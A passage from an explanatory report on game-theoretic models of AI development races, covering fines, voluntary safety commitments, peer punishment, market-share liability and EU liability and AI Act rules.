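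Finally, developers may give up on safety once they expect a rival to trigger the penalty anyway. The regulator can prevent this by also fining whoever causes an accident. In the example of the pause, a developer with three unsafe rivals gains 6 by cutting corners and expects to lose 5.1. A fine of 10 raises the expected loss by 1, to 6.1, which makes being safe the better choice. But if the developers share a flaw that makes them all fail together, the fine would have to exceed 60, which they could not pay.

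### Sanctions and commitments in a race

Han's research group has also modelled penalties that developers impose on each other for unsafe work, without waiting for an accident. In these models, a safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, but it slows itself down too. The punishment could represent a refusal to share knowledge.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses the short race between two developers, with an unsafe speed of 1.5 and a safe speed of 1. In the main examples, punishment reduces the unsafe developer's speed to 0.5. Punishing also slows the safe developer, either to 0.7, in which case it still wins, or to a complete stop.

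Punishing all unsafe work gave poor results whether punishment was cheap or expensive. Cheap punishment made developers safe in much of the innovation zone, where they would have earned more if all had been unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Expensive punishment left unsafe work common in much of the dilemma zone. A regulator could avoid both problems by punishing unsafe work only where the risk was high enough, but it would need to know the risk before the technology was in use.

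Han and colleagues therefore make commitment voluntary. Before the race, each developer can offer to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that signs and then acts unsafely faces punishment, while one that refuses to sign can be unsafe without penalty. Developers willing to sign also act unsafely when their rival refuses. Some sign but leave the punishing to others, which is another second-order free-rider problem.

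In the simulations, when the risk was low, most developers refused to sign and were unsafe. At intermediate risks, developers that signed and punished cheats became the most common. At high risks, most developers were safe without signing anything. Commitments led to less unsafe work in the dilemma zone than punishment alone did, without making developers safe in the innovation zone. The results were similar when developers imitated success more strongly or more weakly.

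The agreement works well because a developer that signs no longer loses the prize to a rival that refuses, since both are then unsafe and finish together. Two signers average B/(2W) each per round. If either refuses, each developer averages (1 − p)sB/(2W). Ignoring the cost of signing, signing is risk-dominant over refusing when p > 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. This is the same threshold above which developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe. Without commitments, always-safe developers need a setback probability above 0.78.

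The same holds if setbacks are collective, failures are independent and either developer's failure ruins both. Both thresholds are then 0.18, so signing is risk-dominant wherever the developers would be better off if all were safe. With a binding agreement, a shared loss can restrain a race at probabilities where it would not do so alone.

Cheats remain a problem if punishing them slows the punisher too much. By the same kind of calculation, a developer that signs and punishes is risk-dominant over one that signs and cheats at any setback probability if punishing slows it only a little, but only above about 0.6 if punishing brings it to a halt. An outside institution can avoid this problem because it punishes cheats without slowing the safe developer. Han and colleagues found that institutional punishment of broken commitments worked much like punishment by peers.

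The model covers only two developers, and a single refusal cancels the agreement. With more developers, a refusal is more likely, so one reckless developer could release all the others from their promises. Han and colleagues leave larger agreements to future work. Their measure of over-regulation again excludes harm to the public.

### How much liability, and under what law

In Choi and colleagues' model of AI deployment, each firm is liable for harm from its own product, in proportion to its market share. The model does not compare this with a penalty on all firms, so it helps more with deciding how much a developer should pay than who should pay.

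A single firm has the right incentive when L = D/(1 + C), where L is its liability, D is the total harm, and C is the benefit to consumers per unit of profit. If D is 6 and C is 2, the right liability is 2. Liability for the full harm would make the firm too cautious, because it would bear all the harm from an unsafe system but receive only a third of the benefit from a safe one.

Competition can make that amount too small. Suppose two firms each have a 40% chance of having an unsafe system, and either both systems are safe or both are unsafe. Each firm can deploy now or test for one period and find out whether its system is safe. A firm that deploys alone expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 in the first period, so the two would earn more in total by waiting. But if the first to deploy keeps 90% of the later market instead of half, deploying first is worth another 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each firm therefore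 deploys early whatever the other does.

In this example, with a liability above 2.1, both firms would wait if each expected the other to. Above 2.7, each would wait whatever the other did. Between these figures, as Choi and colleagues explain, a firm has more reason to deploy early if its rival does, because the two then share the first-period loss. If each firm instead had to pay the full 2 whatever its market share, a firm whose rival deployed early would do better to wait. This calculation goes beyond their model, but it again shows that dividing a charge can weaken it.

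Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the advantage of being first, for instance by supporting AI models that anyone can download and run. They describe a related proposal by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who find that an ordinary tax on expected harm is inadequate because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the danger, and who instead propose regulating experiments and public release in separate stages.

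For a loss too large to collect afterwards, Tan proposed collateral that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests holding the collateral in an account with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond. But a developer that expects complete dominance might be willing to lose the collateral.

Existing law mostly follows the individual model. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them, but not from a competitor whose product played no part. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier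 to prove that an AI system caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

Choi and colleagues argue that direct regulation of risky systems, such as the EU's AI Act, may be necessary when liability can't stop early deployment. When they wrote in May 2026, the Commission had proposed delaying parts of the Act, and the delay is now law. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems will begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
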